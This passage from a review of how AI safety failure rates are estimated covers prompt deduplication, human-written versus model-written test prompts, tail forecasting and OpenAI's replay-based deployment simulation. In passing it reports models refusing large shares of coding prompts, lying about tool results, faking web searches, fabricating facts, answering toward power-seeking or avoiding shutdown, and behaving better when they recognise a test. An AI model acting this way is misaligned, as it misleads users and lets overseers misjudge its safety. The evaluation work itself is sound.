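Removing duplicates, as *Chain of Risk* does for its pool, discards information about how often each prompt is used. Suppose 1,000 users paste the same jailbreak into a chatbot, and the log also holds 99,000 other prompts that are all different. If the jailbreak always works and no other prompt causes a failure, the measured failure rate is 1% before deduplication and about 0.001% after, because the 1,000 copies become one. *Chain of Risk* also removes prompts of unusual length. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* reports that the longer prompts in WildChat were mostly jailbreak attempts, coding requests and writing tasks with large blocks of pasted text, so a length limit could also remove many of the attacks.

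Evaluators often take single prompts out of longer conversations. This may matter little for WildChat, since *WildFeedback* (2024) reports that most WildChat conversations have only one turn. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* checked 100 conversations by hand and found that only 10 of 171 relevant prompts depended on the surrounding text. The result may differ for attacks that build up over several turns.

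### Prompts written by people and by models

A language model can write thousands of test prompts cheaply, and two recent studies compare such prompts with human-written ones. The first is about package hallucinations, in which a model recommends a software package that doesn't exist. An attacker can register a malicious package under the invented name, and its code then runs on the computer of anyone who follows the model's advice.

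Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, built two sets of programming prompts for Python and JavaScript. For the human-written set, they chose 240 topic tags on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and took the 20 most upvoted questions for each. For the other set, they had Llama-2 70B write a coding task based on the official description of each of the most downloaded packages. They made separate versions of both sets for 2023 and for earlier years.

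Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models and checked the package names against the live registries. The table shows the percentage of package mentions that referred to packages that didn't exist:

| Prompts | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, before 2023 | 2.03% | 2.00% | 2.67% | 2.68% | 1.52% |
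| Stack Overflow, 2023 | 3.46% | 2.56% | 3.04% | 4.15% | 1.82% |
| Model-written, before 2023 | 3.79% | 4.56% | 5.37% | 4.97% | 5.37% |
| Model-written, 2023 | 4.19% | 5.13% | 6.15% | 5.70% | 6.28% |

Model-written prompts gave higher failure rates for every model, but the size of the gap varied a lot, and the models ranked differently on the two kinds of prompt. GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest rates on the Stack Overflow questions, but on the model-written prompts it tied for the highest rate in the older set and had the highest in the newer one. An evaluator's conclusion about it would therefore depend on which kind of prompt they used.

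These rates are per package mention. Across all prompts, GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention (5.02%) but the lowest per response (2.15%). Churilov attributes the change in rank mainly to the model's refusals, which include responses without usable code and make up 31.5% of the total.

The second study, *NodeSyn*, reports failures on medical advice and self-harm. Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked a model for "generic" prompts on each subject and also built structured prompts in three steps. First, a fine-tuned model divided the subject into three levels of increasingly specific topics. A second model then searched for documents about those topics and extracted details such as the country and the groups affected. Finally, a template combined the topics and details into prompts. The human-written prompts came from published datasets. An automated rater counted a medical answer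 as a failure if it gave no warning or disclaimer, and a self-harm answer as a failure if it was harmful or risky.

| Subject and model | Human-written | Generic model-written | Structured, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, Model A | 20.28% | 9.00% | 26.74% |
| Medical advice, Model B | 31.80% | 5.10% | 32.29% |
| Medical advice, Model C | 17.51% | 6.90% | 31.25% |
| Medical advice, Model D | 24.88% | 5.10% | 28.82% |
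| Self-harm, Model A | 15.92% | 14.00% | 25.49% |
| Self-harm, Model B | 8.93% | 2.00% | 15.88% |
| Self-harm, Model C | 1.93% | 2.25% | 9.89% |
| Self-harm, Model D | 4.76% | 2.00% | 14.62% |

Generic prompts gave lower failure rates than human-written ones in seven of the eight comparisons, the reverse of the package study. The exception, Model C on self-harm, is a difference of only 0.3 points and may not be real, since human reviewers found errors in 60 of the 700 cases they checked (8.6%). Structured prompts gave the highest rate in every comparison, but for Model B on medical advice their rate was only half a point above that of human-written prompts. The published percentages are consistent with sets of 217 human-written and 288 structured prompts, and chance could easily produce a half-point difference between sets of that size. When the structured prompts used only two levels of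 topics, they gave lower rates than the human-written ones for Models B and D on medical advice.

The direction seems to depend on what the generator started from. A prompt based on a package's description asks for what that package does, so a good answer often needs a specialised package. The model may get that package's name wrong. A highly upvoted Stack Overflow question is more likely to have a well-known answer, which may also be in the model's training data. In the other study, Rashid and colleagues found the generic prompts less nuanced and less implicit than both the human-written and the structured ones. A model asked for prompts about self-harm may produce mainly the obvious questions that safety training already covers. Adding specific circumstances makes the danger harder to recognise. One safety classifier labelled 56% of the structured prompts safe, compared with 14% of the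 human-written ones.

Human-written prompts aren't necessarily typical of users either. One of Rashid and colleagues' medical sources is a toolbox for finding health-equity harms in language models, and their self-harm source is a dataset for detecting suicidal thoughts in social media posts. The Stack Overflow set gives every tag the same number of questions, so a tag with 5,000 questions counts as much as one with a million.

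Neither the curated Stack Overflow questions nor the model-written prompts are a sample of what programmers ask a model. If most programmers want routine code that uses a few famous packages, models could invent packages less often in actual use than on either set. Churilov concludes that rates on the curated questions are lower bounds for actual use, because the model-written prompts reveal failures that the curated ones miss. Those failures show that the curated questions miss some of the situations in which models invent packages, but they don't establish a lower bound.

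Rashid and colleagues judge a dataset by how well it brings out failures, so a higher failure rate counts as better. That standard is reasonable for developers who want to find and fix problems, but not for estimating the failure rate in actual use, because an evaluator could reach 100% by keeping only prompts that cause failures. If the rate in use is 1%, a test result of 2% is a better estimate than 30%.

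A high success rate against unsafe models doesn't guarantee that a test can tell them from safe ones. Kaur gives the example of an attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models. If it succeeds against only 10% of acceptable models, a failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If it succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failed campaign divides those odds by only 1.5.

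### Measuring prompt coverage

The simplest way to compare a test with actual use is to sort the prompts in both by topic and compare the shares. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* found 14,727 prompts on its two subjects, a little under 1% of the 1.7 million WildChat prompts that remained after filtering. If a tenth of a test's prompts were on these subjects, their share would be more than ten times that in the log. But topics can be too broad. A question about securing a home router and one about breaking into a neighbour's have the same topic but very different chances of getting a harmful answer.

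Embeddings allow prompt sets to be compared without predefined topics. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Kaur used this method to compare AdvBench and HarmBench, two public sets of harmful requests, with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The average similarity was 0.19 between benchmark prompts, but only 0.055 between benchmark prompts and user queries. A measure based on the words in the prompts gave 0.18 and 0.057. Two standard measures of the distance between distributions also separated the benchmarks from the user queries.

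The similarity figures are hard to interpret without the average similarity between user queries. A set about one subject will be more similar to itself than to a broad set, even if the broad set includes that subject. If the average similarity between user queries were also about 0.055, the benchmarks would be no further from a typical user query than other user queries are. The distances between distributions take the similarity within each set into account. For a baseline distance, an evaluator could split the user queries at random and measure the distance between the halves.

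Kaur's comparison covers only ordinary use, but a released model also receives attacks. A set of attack prompts could differ greatly from ordinary queries and still resemble the attacks people attempt, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to test this, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

Even a good distance measure may be too insensitive to rare prompts. Maximum mean discrepancy, one of the two measures Kaur used, compares the average positions of the two sets. In the mixture example, suppose the share of risky prompts in use rises from 1% to 2%. The distance between the old and new distributions is only a hundredth of the distance between ordinary and risky prompts, but the failure rate rises by a third, from 0.149% to 0.198%.

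Another approach is to train a classifier to tell test prompts from user prompts, using equal numbers of both. If the two sets come from the same distribution, the classifier can do no better than 50% on fresh prompts. In the mixture example, the best classifier would label ordinary prompts as user prompts and risky ones as test prompts, and would be right 74.5% of the time. If the classifier gives a prompt a probability s of coming from a user, the prompt's weight for reweighting is s/(1 − s). For ordinary prompts, s is about 66% and the weight is 1.98, as before. Prompts with s close to 1 probably belong to types that the test lacks, so the evaluator can read them to see what is missing.

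Even if a classifier can tell two prompt sets apart with only about 50% accuracy, their failure rates may differ by a meaningful amount. If the best possible classifier is right with probability a, the failure rates can differ by at most 2a − 1. At 51% accuracy, that is 2 percentage points, far more than many safety failure rates. An evaluator's classifier may also miss differences that a better one would find.

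Separate failure rates for each type of prompt can show whether a difference in prompts affects the failure rate, which none of these measures can do because they don't use the model's responses. For example, Churilov reports that 4.38% of Claude Haiku 4.5's package mentions in Python were hallucinations, compared with 2.04% in JavaScript. A company that writes only JavaScript can use that figure instead of the overall 3.63%. Each type needs enough prompts for a precise estimate. If 50 prompts produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 5.8%.

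To combine such rates into a single rate for actual use, an evaluator needs to know how common each type is. Outside researchers seldom know this, and *The Garden of Forking Prompts* points out that without public logs such as WildChat, the information stays inside for-profit companies. A developer can avoid some of the problem by sampling real conversations from its own traffic, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI.

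## Forecasts checked against more queries and actual use

A developer can test an estimate more rigorously by forecasting a failure rate or a worst case, then comparing the forecast with the model's behavior on prompts that weren't used for the estimate, or with its behavior after release. This can expose errors that nobody thought to simulate, but it requires either a very large set of extra prompts or access to users' conversations.

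### From a thousand queries to ninety thousand

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, checked their forecasts against extra prompts. They start from q, the probability that a given prompt produces a failure, which they call the "elicitation probability". Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few prompts with the highest q, and more queries bring prompts with even higher q. A developer who has measured q for 1,000 prompts therefore wants to know the highest q to expect among 100,000.

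Let Q(n) be the value of q that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, says that under fairly general conditions the tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel shape, for the score −log(−log q). It follows that

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-\beta}$$

The method fits C and β to the ten highest values in the evaluation set and extends the curve to larger n. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a q above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a q above 1 in 10,000. The power of ten falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method projects that it will fall by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast q is about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

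For the main test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The tested models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each. A failure usually meant producing one specific sentence of harmful instructions, because the probability of a specific sentence can be calculated from the model's token probabilities without sampling. The test compared forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 queries with the highest failure probability, q, among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries.

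The Gumbel method's forecasts of the highest q were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 and was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, and 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. If the average error and the 72% within a factor of ten refer to the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average, and a developer with a single forecast can't tell which group it belongs to.

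They also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries produces the harmful sentence when each is asked once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-q_i)$$

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce one. With 500,000 queries and a 1 in 100,000 chance of failure for each, it is 99.3%. Forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method. These tests went up to 500,000 queries, but only by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000.

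In another setting, the experimenters generated 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that adapt a model to an application) and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

All these tests depend on later queries coming from the same distribution as the evaluation queries, which the experimenters ensured by using one generator for both. The results therefore support extrapolation to more prompts of the same kind. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and users may find new uses for it, but leave both to later work.

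### Hand-made proxies and unseen wordings

Angell and colleagues object that a fixed sentence is a hand-made proxy for risk. A model can give the same instructions in many other ways, and the probability of one sentence does not include those other wordings.

Jones and colleagues had partly addressed this with a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They sampled 100 or 500 responses to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a keyword specific to the substance. The forecasts of the highest q were off by 17 percentage points on average and were right 75% of the time about whether it would exceed 50%. A keyword is still a proxy, and chance in the sampling can inflate both the forecast and the value it is checked against. For example, if every query had a q of exactly 1%, the highest of 10,000 estimates from 100 responses each would typically be 6% or 7%.

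Angell and colleagues replaced the proxy with their importance-sampling estimates, in which a judge labels whole responses. They divided their 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests at random, using 30% to predict the risk on the other 70%. If a share F(τ) of queries has a q no higher than τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

For example, if 1% of the evaluation queries have a q above 10%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will too. Angell and colleagues report that the predictions matched the held-out wordings well at different thresholds, but they show this in a plot and give no numerical error in the main text.

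This test uses a better measure of harm but involves much less extrapolation. The held-out set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, compared with up to 900 times in the tests by Jones and colleagues. Each request also had 25 wordings, so with a random split, nearly every held-out wording has other versions of the same request in the evaluation set. Keeping all the wordings of a request in the same set would have shown whether the method works for new requests.

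### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation makes forecasts for actual use. Williams and colleagues describe it in five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour.
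4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind, and use the share of responses that fail as the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real traffic and compare.

The main test forecast GPT-5.4 Thinking's behaviour from conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking. It covered 20 categories, 11 for disallowed content and nine for deception and similar behaviour. The outcome came from about 700,000 conversations between 12 and 26 March 2026. This table gives half of the categories, in failures per 100,000 responses:

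| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
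| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The largest error was in the forecast for "calculator hacking", which means using the browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search the web. That forecast was 21 times too low. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a web page about the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts for the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, however, the nine largest errors among the 20 categories were all underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates when deciding whether to release a model.

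Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some categories are always far more common than others, so even a simple forecast can correlate highly with observed rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used as the forecast instead.

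### Did the forecasts beat simpler ones?

Williams and colleagues registered in advance comparisons with two rival forecasts. One repeated the previous model's rates. The other came from Challenging Prompts, a set of past conversations chosen because earlier models had failed on them. GPT-5.4's failure rate for hate was 5.7% on that set and 0.039% in actual use, so they used earlier models' results to convert rates on the set into rates in actual use.

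They scored each forecast p against the observed rate r by

$$-\left[r\log p + (1-r)\log(1-p)\right]$$

which is lower for better forecasts. The table shows how many categories the simulation won, with the probability of so large an average advantage if neither method were better:

| Version of the forecasts | Against previous rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
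| 20 April, outcomes not yet seen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered on its web page, but the ones in the main results were made after the release. By then, Williams and colleagues had made the simulation more realistic, though they had not looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they corrected two mistakes that had favoured their method. One was a typing error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7. They say the final result shouldn't count as confirmation. The only forecasts made entirely before release didn't clearly beat either rival.

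The scoring rule gives most weight to common failures. The simulation scored worse overall than the previous rates, but it would have scored better than them if fabricated facts had been excluded. Excluding "lying about tools", its best result, would have increased its overall deficit.

The simulation did better where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, with smaller errors than using the previous rates as the forecast in 8 of 11 categories. But selecting those categories guarantees that a forecast of no change is wrong by at least that factor, and a developer can't select them before release. The comparison on direction is more convincing. Over three releases, the simulation correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases with large changes, compared with 7 for Challenging Prompts. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was correct in 20 and Challenging Prompts in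 16.

OpenAI had also published a forecast with the model, in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The card describes the use of replayed conversations as a pilot, based on earlier research in which the company could predict very large increases. It estimated that 99.9534% of responses would not violate the harassment policy, which leaves 46.6 violations per 100,000. OpenAI expected fewer in actual use because other safeguards would stop some of them. If the card and the later paper count harassment in the same way, the observed rate was higher than the estimate, at 63.4 per 100,000.

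### Failures too rare to forecast

According to OpenAI, the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 200,000 replayed conversations would contain one failure on average. A sample of that size also contains few examples of somewhat more common failures. The forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 for extremism is based on about two responses, and the forecast for calculator hacking on about three. Three responses are compatible with a true rate of up to 4.4 per 100,000, so chance can't explain an observed rate of 35.2. Eshra and colleagues cite this difficulty in measuring low rates as a reason for methods designed for rare events.

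The search for new kinds of failure has a similar limit. Williams and colleagues found no new kind in GPT-5.4's traffic and conclude that none occurred more often than about 3 times in 100,000 responses. This conclusion assumes that their automated search finds every kind that appears at least ten times in the sample. The only evidence for that assumption is that the search found calculator hacking, which was new in GPT-5.1, when they applied it to a simulation of that model's release.

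### Users, tools and settings

Replayed conversations differ from live ones because the users were talking to an older model. Users may ask a better model for harder things, or push back differently when it refuses. Each replay also stops after one response, although Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several.

Williams and colleagues measured the effect of the older conversations by replaying GPT-5.4 on both its own traffic and GPT-5.2's. The model and test environment were the same in both replays, so any difference came from the conversations. They then isolated the effect of the environment by comparing the replay of GPT-5.4's own traffic with the original responses. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They mainly blame a sampling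 system that differed from the one in ChatGPT, which they say they have since fixed.

The factor of 2.5 applies to one change between two similar models. Traffic also changes while a model is in use. In earlier deployments, failure rates typically varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt may have caused some of this variation. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations, and warn that their results don't show how well the method would work if a model's capabilities suddenly expanded.

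Tool use is harder to replay. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files, and an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff and had a second model simulate the tools' replies. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past replies and read-only access to network services to make its replies realistic.

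A third model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable detector might still find differences. In replays of GPT-5.4's own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were also similar to the real ones, which is more direct evidence that the simulated tools don't distort the estimate.

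### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. It can greatly lower the measured failure rate. Suppose a model fails 0.1% of the time when it takes a conversation to be real and 0.01% when it suspects a test. If it suspects 99% of test prompts and 5% of real ones, its failure rate is 0.011% in testing and 0.096% in use, almost nine times as high.

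Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's recognition of tests in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify whole conversations as real use or a test. They had monitors check the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how it was being overseen. The alignment tests covered scheming and cheating on tasks, and the ability tests covered coding, mathematics and research questions.

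| Share of conversations | Real use | Replayed | Alignment tests | Ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | about 100% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

The classifier often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

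Replaying real conversations therefore removes most of the difference in recognition on average. The few conversations that lead to serious failures could still be easier to recognise than the rest. The monitors can find only what the model writes down, so two of the three measures would miss a model that recognised a test without mentioning it. The first measure shows whether the model can recognise a test when asked, which is different from noticing one unprompted.

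### What outsiders can check

Outside researchers can replay public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. Their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 across three models, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data. With WildChat, they also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

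*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the observed rate. Errors for six categories connected with tools and longer tasks were about 37 times as large as those for the other categories. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024 and contains mostly short chats, so it has few conversations in which such failures could occur. Outsiders also can't see a model's full reasoning, but hiding it from the judge raised the average error on misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

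Sheahan and Carroll also compared real prompts with generated ones. They gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 check the responses for any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long test conversations about deception and other serious risks. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. They consider whether common, minor failures drive both rankings, which would make the agreement weak evidence about the serious risks. GPT-5.4 may also have favoured OpenAI's models. Two tests can also rank models identically while giving very different failure rates.

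Anyone can read the dated registration of the GPT-5.4 forecasts and repeat the calculations from the published rates, but only OpenAI can verify the observed rates, because they come from private conversations. Outsiders also can't verify the results of the private replays, how much of the error came from the environment and how much from the conversations, how often real conversations look like tests, or the results for OpenAI staff's coding sessions. WildChat doesn't solve this problem, because its accuracy is known only from OpenAI's comparison with its own traffic. An independent auditor with access to that traffic could draw a fresh sample, apply the same grading instructions and have people check some of the labels.
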